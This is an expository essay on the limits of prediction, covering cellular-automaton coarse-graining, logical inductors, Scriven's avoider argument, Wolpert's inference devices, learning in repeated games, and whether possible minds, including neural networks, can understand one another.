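A room contains roughly 10²⁵ air molecules. According to *Prediction* (2010), nobody can predict any one molecule's path beyond a few collisions, but anyone with a thermostat can predict the room's temperature. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to a system's exact state, which people seldom need.

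Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such simplifications in all 256 of Wolfram's rules. They divided each row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, discarding some detail. They then looked for a new rule for these symbols. Running the old rule for N steps and then simplifying always had to give the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule for one step.

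Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with a 1 if all three were 1, and with a 0 otherwise. The simplified row follows rule 128, which has the shortcut described above. Someone who can't predict the individual cells under rule 146 can still predict which blocks will be all 1s, even millions of steps ahead.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether the other 16, including rule 30, had no simplification or just needed a longer search. But the figure of 240 overstates how much anyone can predict, because the simplified rule is sometimes as complicated as the original. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld regard rule 110 as the only one of the 256 with such a proof, because it can imitate any computer, but that doesn't meet the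 stricter definition of irreducibility. The only predictable simplification they found for rule 110 shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row. *Prediction* describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at a coarser grain, which overstates a result that Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial.

A predictor also can't assume that the predictable features are the ones that matter. The shortcut for rule 146 predicts only what happens to solid blocks. When a chess player faces a much stronger opponent, a spectator can predict the result, which luckily is also the feature most people care about.

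### Outputs that look random

A short program can generate a sequence that no known fast method can predict. Modern encryption relies on this. A program can stretch a secret key of 256 bits into billions of pseudorandom bits, which no known fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such a test is impossible, but cryptographers have looked hard for one.

| Sequence | Kolmogorov complexity | Can a fast program learn to predict it? |
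|---|---|---|
| 010101… | A few bits | Yes |
| A million coin tosses, repeated for ever | About a million bits | Yes |
| Output of an encryption program with a 256-bit key | Perhaps a few thousand bits | Not by any known method |
| Endless coin tosses | Infinite | No |

A cheap phone can therefore produce outputs that are harder to predict than a grandmaster's moves. Turing used a small program on the Manchester computer to make the same point. An agent doesn't need to be more intelligent than its opponent to hide its next move, as when a program bluffs at poker.

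Whether a sequence looks random depends on what the observer can compute. The digits of π are determined, but the 10^1,000,000th digit looks random to anyone who can't compute it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) therefore defines pseudorandomness relative to a particular reasoner. Roughly, a sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method available to that reasoner can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the proportion of true statements differs from p.

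### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

The sensible probability that a far-off digit of π is a 7 is about 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory can't justify this answer. The rules of arithmetic determine the digit, so the theory requires anyone who is certain of the rules to be certain of the digit. The same problem arose with the club player who hadn't finished thinking through the queen sacrifice.

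Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. The only condition on the prices is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

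Suppose the algorithm kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one far-off digit after another. A trader could sell one share in each statement for 30 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, or 10 cents on average. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, by about 20 cents a share on average, so a logical inductor must stop charging 30 cents. If no efficient method predicts these digits, its prices settle at about 10 cents, long before it could compute the digits.

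The same condition leads the algorithm to sensible beliefs about whether programs halt. If an efficient procedure lists programs that all halt, the algorithm learns, by day n, to give a probability close to 100 percent that the nth program halts, even if running that program would take far longer. If the listed programs never halt, it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable length of time, even when there is no proof that they run for ever. This doesn't contradict the undecidability of the halting problem, because the algorithm learns patterns over a long list and may be wrong about any particular program.

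The algorithm also handles a version of the diagonal construction, in which a statement is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below 50 percent on a certain day. A confident answer either way would be wrong. Over a series of such statements, the algorithm's probabilities approach 50 percent, so it stops being confidently wrong, although it still can't predict which statements are true.

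Good probabilities may look bad for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of statements, each ten times larger than the last. The statements in a group are either all true or all false, depending on whether one far-off digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute the digit should give each statement 50 percent. But if a group of a billion turns out to be true, the reasoner will have given 50 percent to a billion true statements in a row. The same could happen to someone forecasting an agent's decisions if a million of them depended on one calculation that the forecaster couldn't do.

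Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time very inefficiently, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes. The theorems show that a reasoner can have sensible expectations about computations it has no time to run, but they don't guarantee a good forecast of any particular program by any particular date.

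## Can two minds predict each other?

Predicting another mind is different from predicting the digits of π, which stay the same whatever anyone guesses. A poker player or a negotiator may work out what the other side expects and do something else, so each side has to predict a mind that is also predicting it.

### An agent that defies the prediction

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows. He imagined an agent whose main aim is to prove the predictor wrong. Later writers call this agent the avoider.

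Suppose a diner values pasta at 8 and soup at 5, and would enjoy proving a predictor wrong by an extra 4. If the predictor expects pasta, soup is worth 5 + 4 = 9, so the diner orders soup. If the predictor expects soup, pasta is worth 12. In general, an agent always prefers to defy the prediction if

u > max v − min v,

where v is the value of each option when the predictor expects it and u is the bonus for a surprise. The avoider must also have all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. Scriven's argument then runs as follows:

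1. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the diner will order pasta.
2. The diner has the same information, so he can work out that the predictor expects pasta.
3. He therefore orders soup.
4. This contradicts the first step, so the information doesn't imply any correct prediction.

This is the diagonal construction again, with a person, the avoider, who does the opposite of whatever the predictor expects. This holds even if the prediction is secret, because the avoider can work it out. If the predictor anticipates the defiance and changes the prediction, the avoider can work out that change too.

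Scriven accepted several limits to his argument. The predictor can still succeed if it knows something without the avoider realising, and it should save this advantage for when a lot is at stake. Anyone can explain the choice afterwards. An avoider with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors, because if n predictors each name a different option, one of them must be right.

Scriven's proof is about an avoider who can match the predictor. A more intelligent predictor might notice a pattern in the avoider's past choices that the avoider had missed. Scriven counts such a discovery as new information, so his proof wouldn't apply.

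### Can both finish the calculation?

Scriven's argument also assumes that both sides have time to think. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson questioned this a year later in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They pointed out that the predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, which includes the avoider's calculation of what the predictor will do. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to.

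To see the problem, suppose there are no shortcuts, so each must go through all the other's steps and add at least one of its own. If the predictor takes P steps and the avoider takes A, then

P ≥ A + 1 and A ≥ P + 1.

Together these give P ≥ P + 2, which is impossible, so at least one of them can't finish. A predictor with 1,001 steps might predict an avoider limited to 1,000, but an avoider with 1,002 steps could defy that predictor.

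Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider it can't predict. But Scriven wanted a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict, which requires that the avoider and the predictor can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe they can, and treat Scriven's argument as evidence that they can't. Letting the avoider delay its choice for as long as necessary would not help, because a predictor with the same freedom could keep calculating too, and neither would ever finish.

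This reply seems right, and it implies that if both sides know the same facts and there are no shortcuts, the one with more computing power has the advantage, whether it is trying to predict or to avoid prediction. That supports part of the popular view of more intelligent minds, since a much faster mind could predict a slower one even if the slower one was trying to defy the prediction.

### When the predictor has to announce its answer

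Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a version in which speed doesn't matter. A box has a red light and a green light. The predictor must tell the box which light it will flash, and the box then flashes the other one. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because the predictor fails even if physical laws fully determine what the box will do and the predictor can calculate without limit.

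The box is otherwise easy to predict. If somebody else tells it "red", anyone can predict that it will flash green. A predictor can also be right if it keeps its prediction from the box, but any prediction it tells the box will be wrong.

Philosophers disagree about why the predictor fails. Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe can know the universe's complete state, which it would need to know to be certain of the future. Under relativity, for example, a signal that hadn't reached the predictor when it spoke could still reach the box. This is a good reason to doubt that anything could predict everything, but predicting a box on a table doesn't require knowing about distant stars. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, raises a similar objection to explanations based on imprecise measurement, since a designer could make the box insensitive to small errors.

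Ismael's other explanation fits the box better. The prediction is one of the causes of the event it predicts, and the box responds to the prediction in a way that makes it false. Dorst notes that an intelligence watching from outside the universe wouldn't have this problem, because its predictions couldn't reach the box.

Victor Gijsbers argues that undecidability lies behind every example of the paradox. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that in some clear examples everyone can work out what will happen. Suppose the predictor always says "red" when it can't find a correct answer to announce. The box will then flash green, and the predictor can know this in advance. Rummens is right about this case, which involves no unanswerable question. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further, arguing that the paradox has no implications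 for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is reasonable if predictions can stay secret, but some forecasters have to publish theirs.

A published forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for its effect. Scriven discusses a result of this kind by the economist Herbert Simon. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote without a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of p percent then leads to a vote of

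60 − 0.5(p − 50).

This equals p when p is about 56.7, so a pollster who announces 56.7 percent will be right. In Scriven's counterexample, some voters desert a candidate if the forecast says he will win. Suppose they make up 12 percent of the electorate. The candidate gets 48 percent if the forecast is above 50 percent, and 60 percent if it is not, so every forecast is wrong.

Announcing a prediction can also make it come true. If two friends want to meet and one says, "We'll both be at the station at noon," the other has a good reason to go there. Two minds that want the same thing may therefore predict each other easily, even if neither could predict the other as an opponent.

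### Wolpert's inference devices

Scriven's argument requires someone who wants to defy the predictor. In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved limits on mutual prediction that hold regardless of what anyone wants, what the laws of physics are, or how much computing power the predictors have.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simplified account. Let u be a complete history of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions of u. The setup, X(u), describes how the device is prepared, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion, Y(u), is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

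The device infers a quantity Γ(u) if, for every possible value γ, it has some setup x such that, in every history where X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

For example, to infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon, the device needs one setup that always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and one that always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?" The device fails if either answer is wrong in even one possible history.

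No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that correctly answers the question "Will your answer to this be no?", which would mean answering yes exactly when it answers no. A second device might be able to infer the first device's conclusion, but the two together also count as a single device, which can't infer its own conclusion.

Wolpert's theorem about pairs states that two distinguishable devices can't infer each other. Devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and asks Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" There are four possible results.

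| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

If Bob can infer Alice's conclusion, he has a setup that makes his answer always equal hers. If Alice can infer Bob's, she has a setup that makes her answer always the opposite of his. Since the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history. Bob's answer would then have to both equal Alice's and differ from it.

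The theorem allows much partial prediction. Exactly one of Alice and Bob is right each time, so each could be right half the time, or Bob could always be right and Alice never. Both can be right if each is instead asked "Will the other answer yes?" If their questions always matched, they could even infer each other fully, because they would then not be distinguishable, as the theorem requires. The theorem is only about their answers to these questions, so they might still predict each other's chess moves or choice of lunch very accurately.

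One-way prediction can also remain possible. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. Scriven had similarly remarked that, under certain conditions, only monotheism is compatible with omniscience.

The theorem doesn't imply that the more intelligent device will be the one that succeeds. Its proof doesn't involve intelligence or even foresight. Wolpert's limits apply even if a device gives its "prediction" after the event, which his definition allows. They follow from demanding a guaranteed answer to every question about another device's answer, which is far more than useful prediction requires.

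### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

Perfectly rational players sometimes can't learn to predict each other, even when they play repeatedly. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows this with matching pennies, a game in which two players show heads or tails at the same moment. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins otherwise.

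If the prize is always a dollar, each player should choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Neither can predict which side the other will show next, but each can correctly predict the probabilities, which Foster and Young count as successful prediction.

Now suppose the prizes are snacks and neither player knows how much the other likes them. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B some chips. Over ten rounds, B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. A therefore expects B to show tails next and decides to show tails too. But if B is a good predictor, she expects this and shows heads.

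If each player picks a side for certain, at least one has predicted badly. So if both are to predict well, at least one must choose at random, and a perfectly rational player does this only when both sides have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, her tastes must satisfy

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake),

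where u is how much she values each result. If her tastes are numbers drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that they fit this equation exactly is zero. Even a tiny difference would lead her to choose the better side every time.

This version assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn. In the published paper, they conclude that the predicted probabilities in such games are substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time. An outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour.

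The result depends on players responding to even the smallest difference in value, which real people and programs rarely do. Mutual prediction can be easier when players are slightly less rational. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players can learn to predict each other if they choose nearly the best reply and drop a theory about their opponent when recent play contradicts it.

### The grain of truth

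In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth. A grain of truth means that each player gives the other's real strategy some positive probability, however small.

John Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player in the snack game believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and tries to learn the bias. To each player, one side will almost always look slightly better, so they will choose it with certainty. Neither player is tossing a coin, so neither considered the other's real strategy possible. If they add these strategies to their beliefs, their best replies change, and the new replies may also be missing from their beliefs.

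In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a collection of strategies large enough to avoid this problem. It contains every strategy that a program can carry out and the best replies of players who assign probabilities to the strategies in the collection. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle.

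Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with a probability above 50 percent, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, so it answers yes half the time and no half the time, at random. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 50 percent, and the oracle is not wrong because the rules allow either answer at that threshold. The program's output on any single occasion is still unpredictable.

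This is consistent with Foster and Young's result. Their players' tastes come from a continuous range, so no belief can give positive probability to every possible opponent. Leike and colleagues consider only opponents that a program can describe with the oracle's help. These opponents can be put in an infinite list, and a player can give each one a positive probability.

Players who don't know the rules of the game may still do badly, because they may never try the actions that would teach them the rules. Leike and colleagues showed that players can come close to equilibrium if they occasionally pick one possible account of their situation, with a chance equal to the probability they currently give it, and act for a while as if it were true. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the work to games whose rules the players know, and showed that play in these games converges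 in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. Programs can approximate the oracle but can't compute it exactly. The results show that players' beliefs about each other's beliefs can be consistent, but not that real players could form such beliefs in a reasonable time.

### Reasoning one level deeper

When people reason about each other's reasoning, they usually stop after a few steps. In the 1990s economists began to describe this with level-k models. A level-0 player follows a habit or chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. By definition, a player has no model of anyone at the same level or above. To model an opponent one level deeper, the player would have to model someone who is already modelling the player's own reasoning.

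In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel tested how well people predict each other by asking them to choose a number from 0 to 100. The winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players, who don't reason about the others, average 50, then level-1 players choose two-thirds of that, about 33, and level-2 players choose about 22. Repeating this step endlessly leads to 0. The average first choice was about 37, which made the target about 25, so a player who stopped at 22 would have beaten one who reasoned all the way to 0.

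The same thing can happen in matching pennies. Suppose level-0 players always show heads.

| Level | Player who wants a match | Player who wants a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |
| 5 | Heads | Tails |

A level-2 player who wants a match shows tails and loses to a level-3 opponent, who shows heads. But the same player beats a level-5 opponent, who shows tails because she expects a level-4 player. Deeper reasoning helps only if the player also knows how deeply the opponent reasons. A more intelligent mind could probably learn a weaker player's level by watching for long enough, and would then win nearly every round.

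### How a weaker player can avoid prediction

The weaker player can prevent this by giving up on outguessing the opponent and tossing the coin. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the chance of a match is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

If the weaker player chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, they have a 50 percent chance of winning each round, however intelligent the opponent is. Knowing about the coin, or having seen every earlier toss, doesn't help the opponent. Over 100 rounds, the weaker player has about a 96 percent chance of winning between 40 and 60. The opponent can do better only by predicting the toss itself or seeing the coin in time to react.

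With more options, random choice protects the weaker player even more. An opponent who has to guess one of n equally likely options is right one time in n. Scriven gives the example of an attacker choosing which city to bomb. A defender who concentrates all its missiles around the right city has a 75 percent chance of stopping the attack. If the attacker chooses at random, concentrating the missiles around one city stops the attack 37.5 percent of the time with two cities and 15 percent of the time with five.

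People are bad at choosing randomly without help. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs each built a simple machine that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in its opponent's choices. The machines beat most of the people who played them, even though the people were far more intelligent and would have done better by flipping a coin to make each choice.

Even a fair coin may give the wrong odds. Suppose the player who wants a match wins 3 points when both coins show heads, 1 when both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If she tosses a fair coin, her opponent can always show tails and limit her to an average of 0.5 points per round. She does better by showing heads at random a quarter of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.75 points whatever her opponent does. In poker the right odds are much harder to work out, so a stronger player can have an advantage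 without predicting any particular bluff.

Random choice also costs too much when some options are simply bad, which is why the club player expected to beat RandomBlue.

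## If possible minds are infinitely many, are they unknowable to one another?

Two people playing matching pennies know the rules, and each knows that the other wants to win. Minds in general might have much less in common. It is easy to prove that there are infinitely many possible minds, but this has almost no bearing on whether they can know one another. A popular argument to the contrary is that possible minds must be unknowable to us and to one another because there are infinitely many of them, nearly all unlike ours.

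### Minds as numbers

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, describes a mind as an intelligence that has a real or simulated body and knows things about its surroundings. He assumes that minds are entirely physical, so a computer could in principle simulate any human or animal mind accurately. Every mind then corresponds to a program, which is a string of 0s and 1s that we can read as a whole number. For example, 101010 is 42 in binary. Most numbers encode gibberish, but every mind corresponds to many numbers, because a programmer can add comments to a program without changing what it does.

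To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy starts with a mind M whose favourite number is N. He then copies M and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1, copies the result and changes its number to N + 2, and so on. If a single different fact makes a different mind, the series never ends. In a second proof, one mind waits a nanosecond after each step of its computation, the next waits two nanoseconds, and so on. The revised version of the paper, *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (2023), still starts by treating all minds as software and derives an infinite range of them.

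Both proofs are correct, but they count even slightly different minds as separate. Yampolskiy accepts that, taken to an extreme, the idea implies that people become different minds whenever they learn something. By that count, someone reading a newspaper would become many different minds, and their friends would still understand all of them.

Each mind in the first series is M with some whole number as its favourite, so one sentence also describes them all. Anyone who knows M knows everything about each of these minds except its favourite number, and can ask for that. The minds in the second series give M's answers at different speeds. An infinite set can still be very uniform, like the even numbers, which are all divisible by two.

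However, an infinite series of different minds must include some whose programs are longer than any given length, because only finitely many programs fit within that length. In the first series, for example, some minds have a favourite number with more digits than anyone could learn in a lifetime. If there is a barrier to knowing these minds, it comes from the size of some of them.

### The pigeonhole argument

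Yampolskiy's own argument that people can't fully understand some minds is based on size. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, he reasons, and some minds have far more. He then applies the pigeonhole principle. If a person represents each state of a larger mind by one of their own states, at least two of the larger mind's states must share a representation, so the person can't tell them apart.

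This is true, but it sets a standard for understanding that even two minds of equal size can't meet. If one used all its states to represent the other's, it would have none left for thinking about anything else, including what the other mind will do next.

A predictor also doesn't need to tell all the states apart. Suppose a machine counts upwards in binary with 20 digits, starts again from zero when it runs out, and shows only the last digit of its count. It has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states, but its output alternates between 0 and 1, so a predictor with one bit of memory can get every output right.

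Computer scientists call two states of a machine equivalent if the machine will give the same outputs from either one, whatever inputs it receives later. The predictor only has to distinguish states that aren't equivalent, and how many of these there are depends on what the machine outputs.

| What the counter shows | States the predictor must tell apart | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | None |
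| The last digit | 2 | 1 bit |
| The last three digits | 8 | 3 bits |
| All 20 digits | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

The pigeonhole argument works when the counter shows all 20 digits, because a predictor with less than 20 bits of memory must then get some outputs wrong. Similarly, if a mind has memorised a large library and can be asked for the third word on any page, no one with a smaller memory could predict all its answers. But this doesn't make the mind strange, since it might think exactly as its predictor does and just remember more.

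Writing things down removes much of the difficulty. For example, 20 marks on paper are enough to keep track of the counter. A person who can always buy another notebook has no fixed number of states, though the larger mind could use notebooks too. But tracking a very large mind by hand would take far too long, as it would with Deep Blue, and someone who copied out every state correctly might still have no idea what the mind was doing.

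### Must minds that predict each other be identical?

Yampolskiy says that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs when given the same inputs. For example, two minds that see the start of a number sequence understand each other if they expect the same numbers to follow. This definition confuses understanding with resemblance. A chess coach may see exactly why a beginner moved the queen into danger, even though she wouldn't make that move herself. By this definition, the coach doesn't understand the beginner, while another beginner who makes the same mistake does.

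He then gives a better definition, in which one mind understands what another does if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. The coach meets this definition, which also allows understanding to go in only one direction, as it often does between adults and small children.

He concludes from this that two minds would have to be identical to predict each other perfectly. This is wrong, because two programs can predict each other perfectly and never give the same answer. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and one is always right while the other is always wrong. Each also contains the other's rule and keeps a private record of what it expects the other to reply. If someone asks whether 91 is prime, the first says no, the second says yes, and each has recorded the other's reply correctly.

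Yampolskiy's conclusion would follow only if predicting an answer were the same as giving it. Being identical doesn't guarantee prediction either, since two copies of a program that decides by tossing a real coin can't predict each other's choices. And if the questions can be about the programs' own predictions, Wolpert's theorem can rule out perfect mutual prediction even for two programs of the same design.

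### Are most possible minds beyond us?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) claim in *Artificial Fun* that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. They treat possible minds as possible methods of thinking, and argue that people can carry out only a limited number of these. But a method that no human can carry out may still be stupid. The nanosecond proof constructs an infinite series of slower minds from any mind, so if speed is part of intelligence, there are infinitely many minds less intelligent than any given person.

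"Most" also has no fixed meaning for an infinite collection. Half of the whole numbers are odd if we list them in the usual order, but two thirds are odd if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on. The proportion of possible minds that are intelligent depends in the same way on how we order the minds.

A mind can be familiar even if it has no short description. This is a problem for what seems to be a better argument that most minds are beyond us, the one from Kolmogorov complexity. The argument is that most long programs have no description much shorter than themselves, so we can't summarise them. But if we fill a spare part of M's memory with a trillion random bits, there are 2 to the power of a trillion ways to do it, and almost none of the resulting minds has a short description, even though they are all M with different things in memory.

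No one will meet a mind chosen at random from all possible minds. Evolution, engineers and training produce minds, and each favours some kinds over others. For example, the training program, the training text and a record of the random choices made during training completely determine a language model. Together they form a long description, because the text is enormous, but people wrote much of that text.

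### How different could minds be?

The British computer scientist Aaron Sloman wrote in 1984 about what he called the space of possible minds. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes his view that this space has many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", rather than being a continuum from less mind to more or a dichotomy between things with minds and things without. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for the essence of mind and compare in detail what squirrels, spiders, elephants, people and machines can do.

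This is a reason to expect large differences between minds. If minds vary in many separate ways, a mind may be better than ours at some things, worse at others, and lack some of our abilities altogether. A person couldn't understand such a mind just by imagining more of what people already have, as they could if minds varied along a single scale. Comparisons such as insect to human and human to superintelligence are then likely to mislead, because they assume a single scale.

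But Sloman thought that people could make sense of these differences. In a talk, *Can we design a mind*, he argued that the possible designs have an intelligible structure, which limited what evolution could produce. He was opposing the view that evolved minds are inherently unintelligible, a tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. As a first approximation, he offered a scheme called CogAff, which classifies a mind's parts by whether they perceive, process or act, and by whether they react, deliberate or monitor the mind's own thinking. These nine categories aren't enough to predict how a particular mind will behave, but they give people some idea of what to look for in a strange one.

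In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky argues that two AI systems might be less alike than a person and a petunia. All living things share some machinery, such as the protein ATP synthase, which is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. AI systems need not share anything of the kind. He considers it a trick question to ask what AIs will do, because the term "AI" covers such a wide range of possible systems.

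He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim that they all share some property has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. That number has about 300 billion digits. So he advises against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

This is good advice about what minds want, but a claim about all minds can be true even if it has many chances to be false. For instance, a single proof shows that none of these programs can solve the halting problem. The argument also doesn't count against claims about most minds, or about minds of a particular origin. Nor does it imply that any particular mind is unknowable, since it concerns minds in general. Yudkowsky himself concludes that people should explain what a mind does by how it is made, which is possible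 only if they can learn something about its construction.

### Why minds might think alike

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people could talk to intelligent aliens if the aliens wanted to cooperate. One of his two reasons was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations. A mind that couldn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, and so couldn't learn from experience.

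His second reason, which he called sparseness, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest Turing machines, the elementary computers Turing described in 1936, and watched what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols by one, which Minsky regarded as counting. He inferred that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will come across arithmetic long before it finds anything that merely resembles it.

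Minsky also tried to alter arithmetic slightly. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, we have to change the properties of all the other numbers to match, and we end up with ordinary arithmetic under new names. If we instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 is 3. He thought a system like that would be useless for keeping track of real things.

His thesis that anything like arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated is too strong. Clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, resembles ordinary arithmetic but differs from it, and is simple and useful. This counterexample does little to weaken his main point, since children learn both systems. Another weakness of the experiment as evidence is that which processes count as simplest depends on the kind of machine. A list of the simplest cellular automata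 would begin quite differently.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and they are weakest for minds more advanced than ours. He accepted that they might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when a species is still concerned with survival and control of its surroundings. Communication with aliens far beyond that stage might be infeasible, though he hoped such aliens would still keep track of space and time. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. Sparseness doesn't help predict a mind's goals either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a goal and its opposite can be almost equally simple, so two minds might want opposite things even if they agree about arithmetic.

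### Do neural networks arrive at the same ideas?

Researchers can test part of Minsky's theory by training many neural networks and looking inside them. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned clock arithmetic with 113 hours. Without being given a method, it had learned to represent each number as a position on several circles and to add two numbers by combining their angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that similar networks sometimes used a different method, based on the midpoint between two positions on a circle. Small details of a network's design could affect which method it learned. The shared use of circles supports Minsky, but the different methods show that two networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

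In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they gave about 1,000 pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten others that a network represented as most similar, and counted how many of these neighbours two networks shared.

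Better language models agreed more closely with vision networks, but the highest agreement was only about 16 percent. Chance alone would give about 1 percent, so the networks did share something, though most of their neighbours were still different. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

Stronger evidence of shared structure came in 2025, when Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the numerical codes that different text models use for sentences, without matching any sentence in one code to the same sentence in the other. This is like learning a foreign language from unrelated books in that language and your own, which is possible only if the two languages divide up the world in much the same way.

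Fabian Gröger and colleagues cast doubt on the broader hypothesis in 2026. They found that common measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get larger, whether or not the networks have become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

All these models learned from human photographs, captions and writing, and many have similar designs. They may agree because of what they share, so they are poor substitutes for aliens. Networks can also become more alike without becoming more like us. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image networks rely partly on patterns that are useful for classifying pictures but invisible to people. Different networks pick up similar patterns, which is one reason why an image altered to fool one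 network often fools others.

### Could we recognise a completely alien mind?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of the idea of a mind whose concepts are entirely different from ours. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson linked having a scheme to having a language, so speakers share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language whose sentences were largely true but couldn't be translated into ours.

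He thought that this description had no clear meaning, because we don't understand truth independently of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to pair every sentence with its translation, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." If we couldn't translate any part of a language, we couldn't produce such statements, and Davidson saw no other way to explain what it would mean for the language to be largely true.

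Davidson's other argument is about how anyone begins to interpret a stranger. Suppose we know only which sentences the stranger accepts as true. We need to know what the stranger believes to work out what the sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is to start by assuming that the stranger is right about most things. For example, a friend watches a ketch, a two-masted boat, sail by and admires the "yawl", which is a slightly different boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently from us and hasn't made a mistake about the boat.

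Davidson called this assumption charity and thought we have no choice but to make it. As a result, according to Lepore's *Conceptual schemes* (1998), any successful interpreter must conclude that a speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own.

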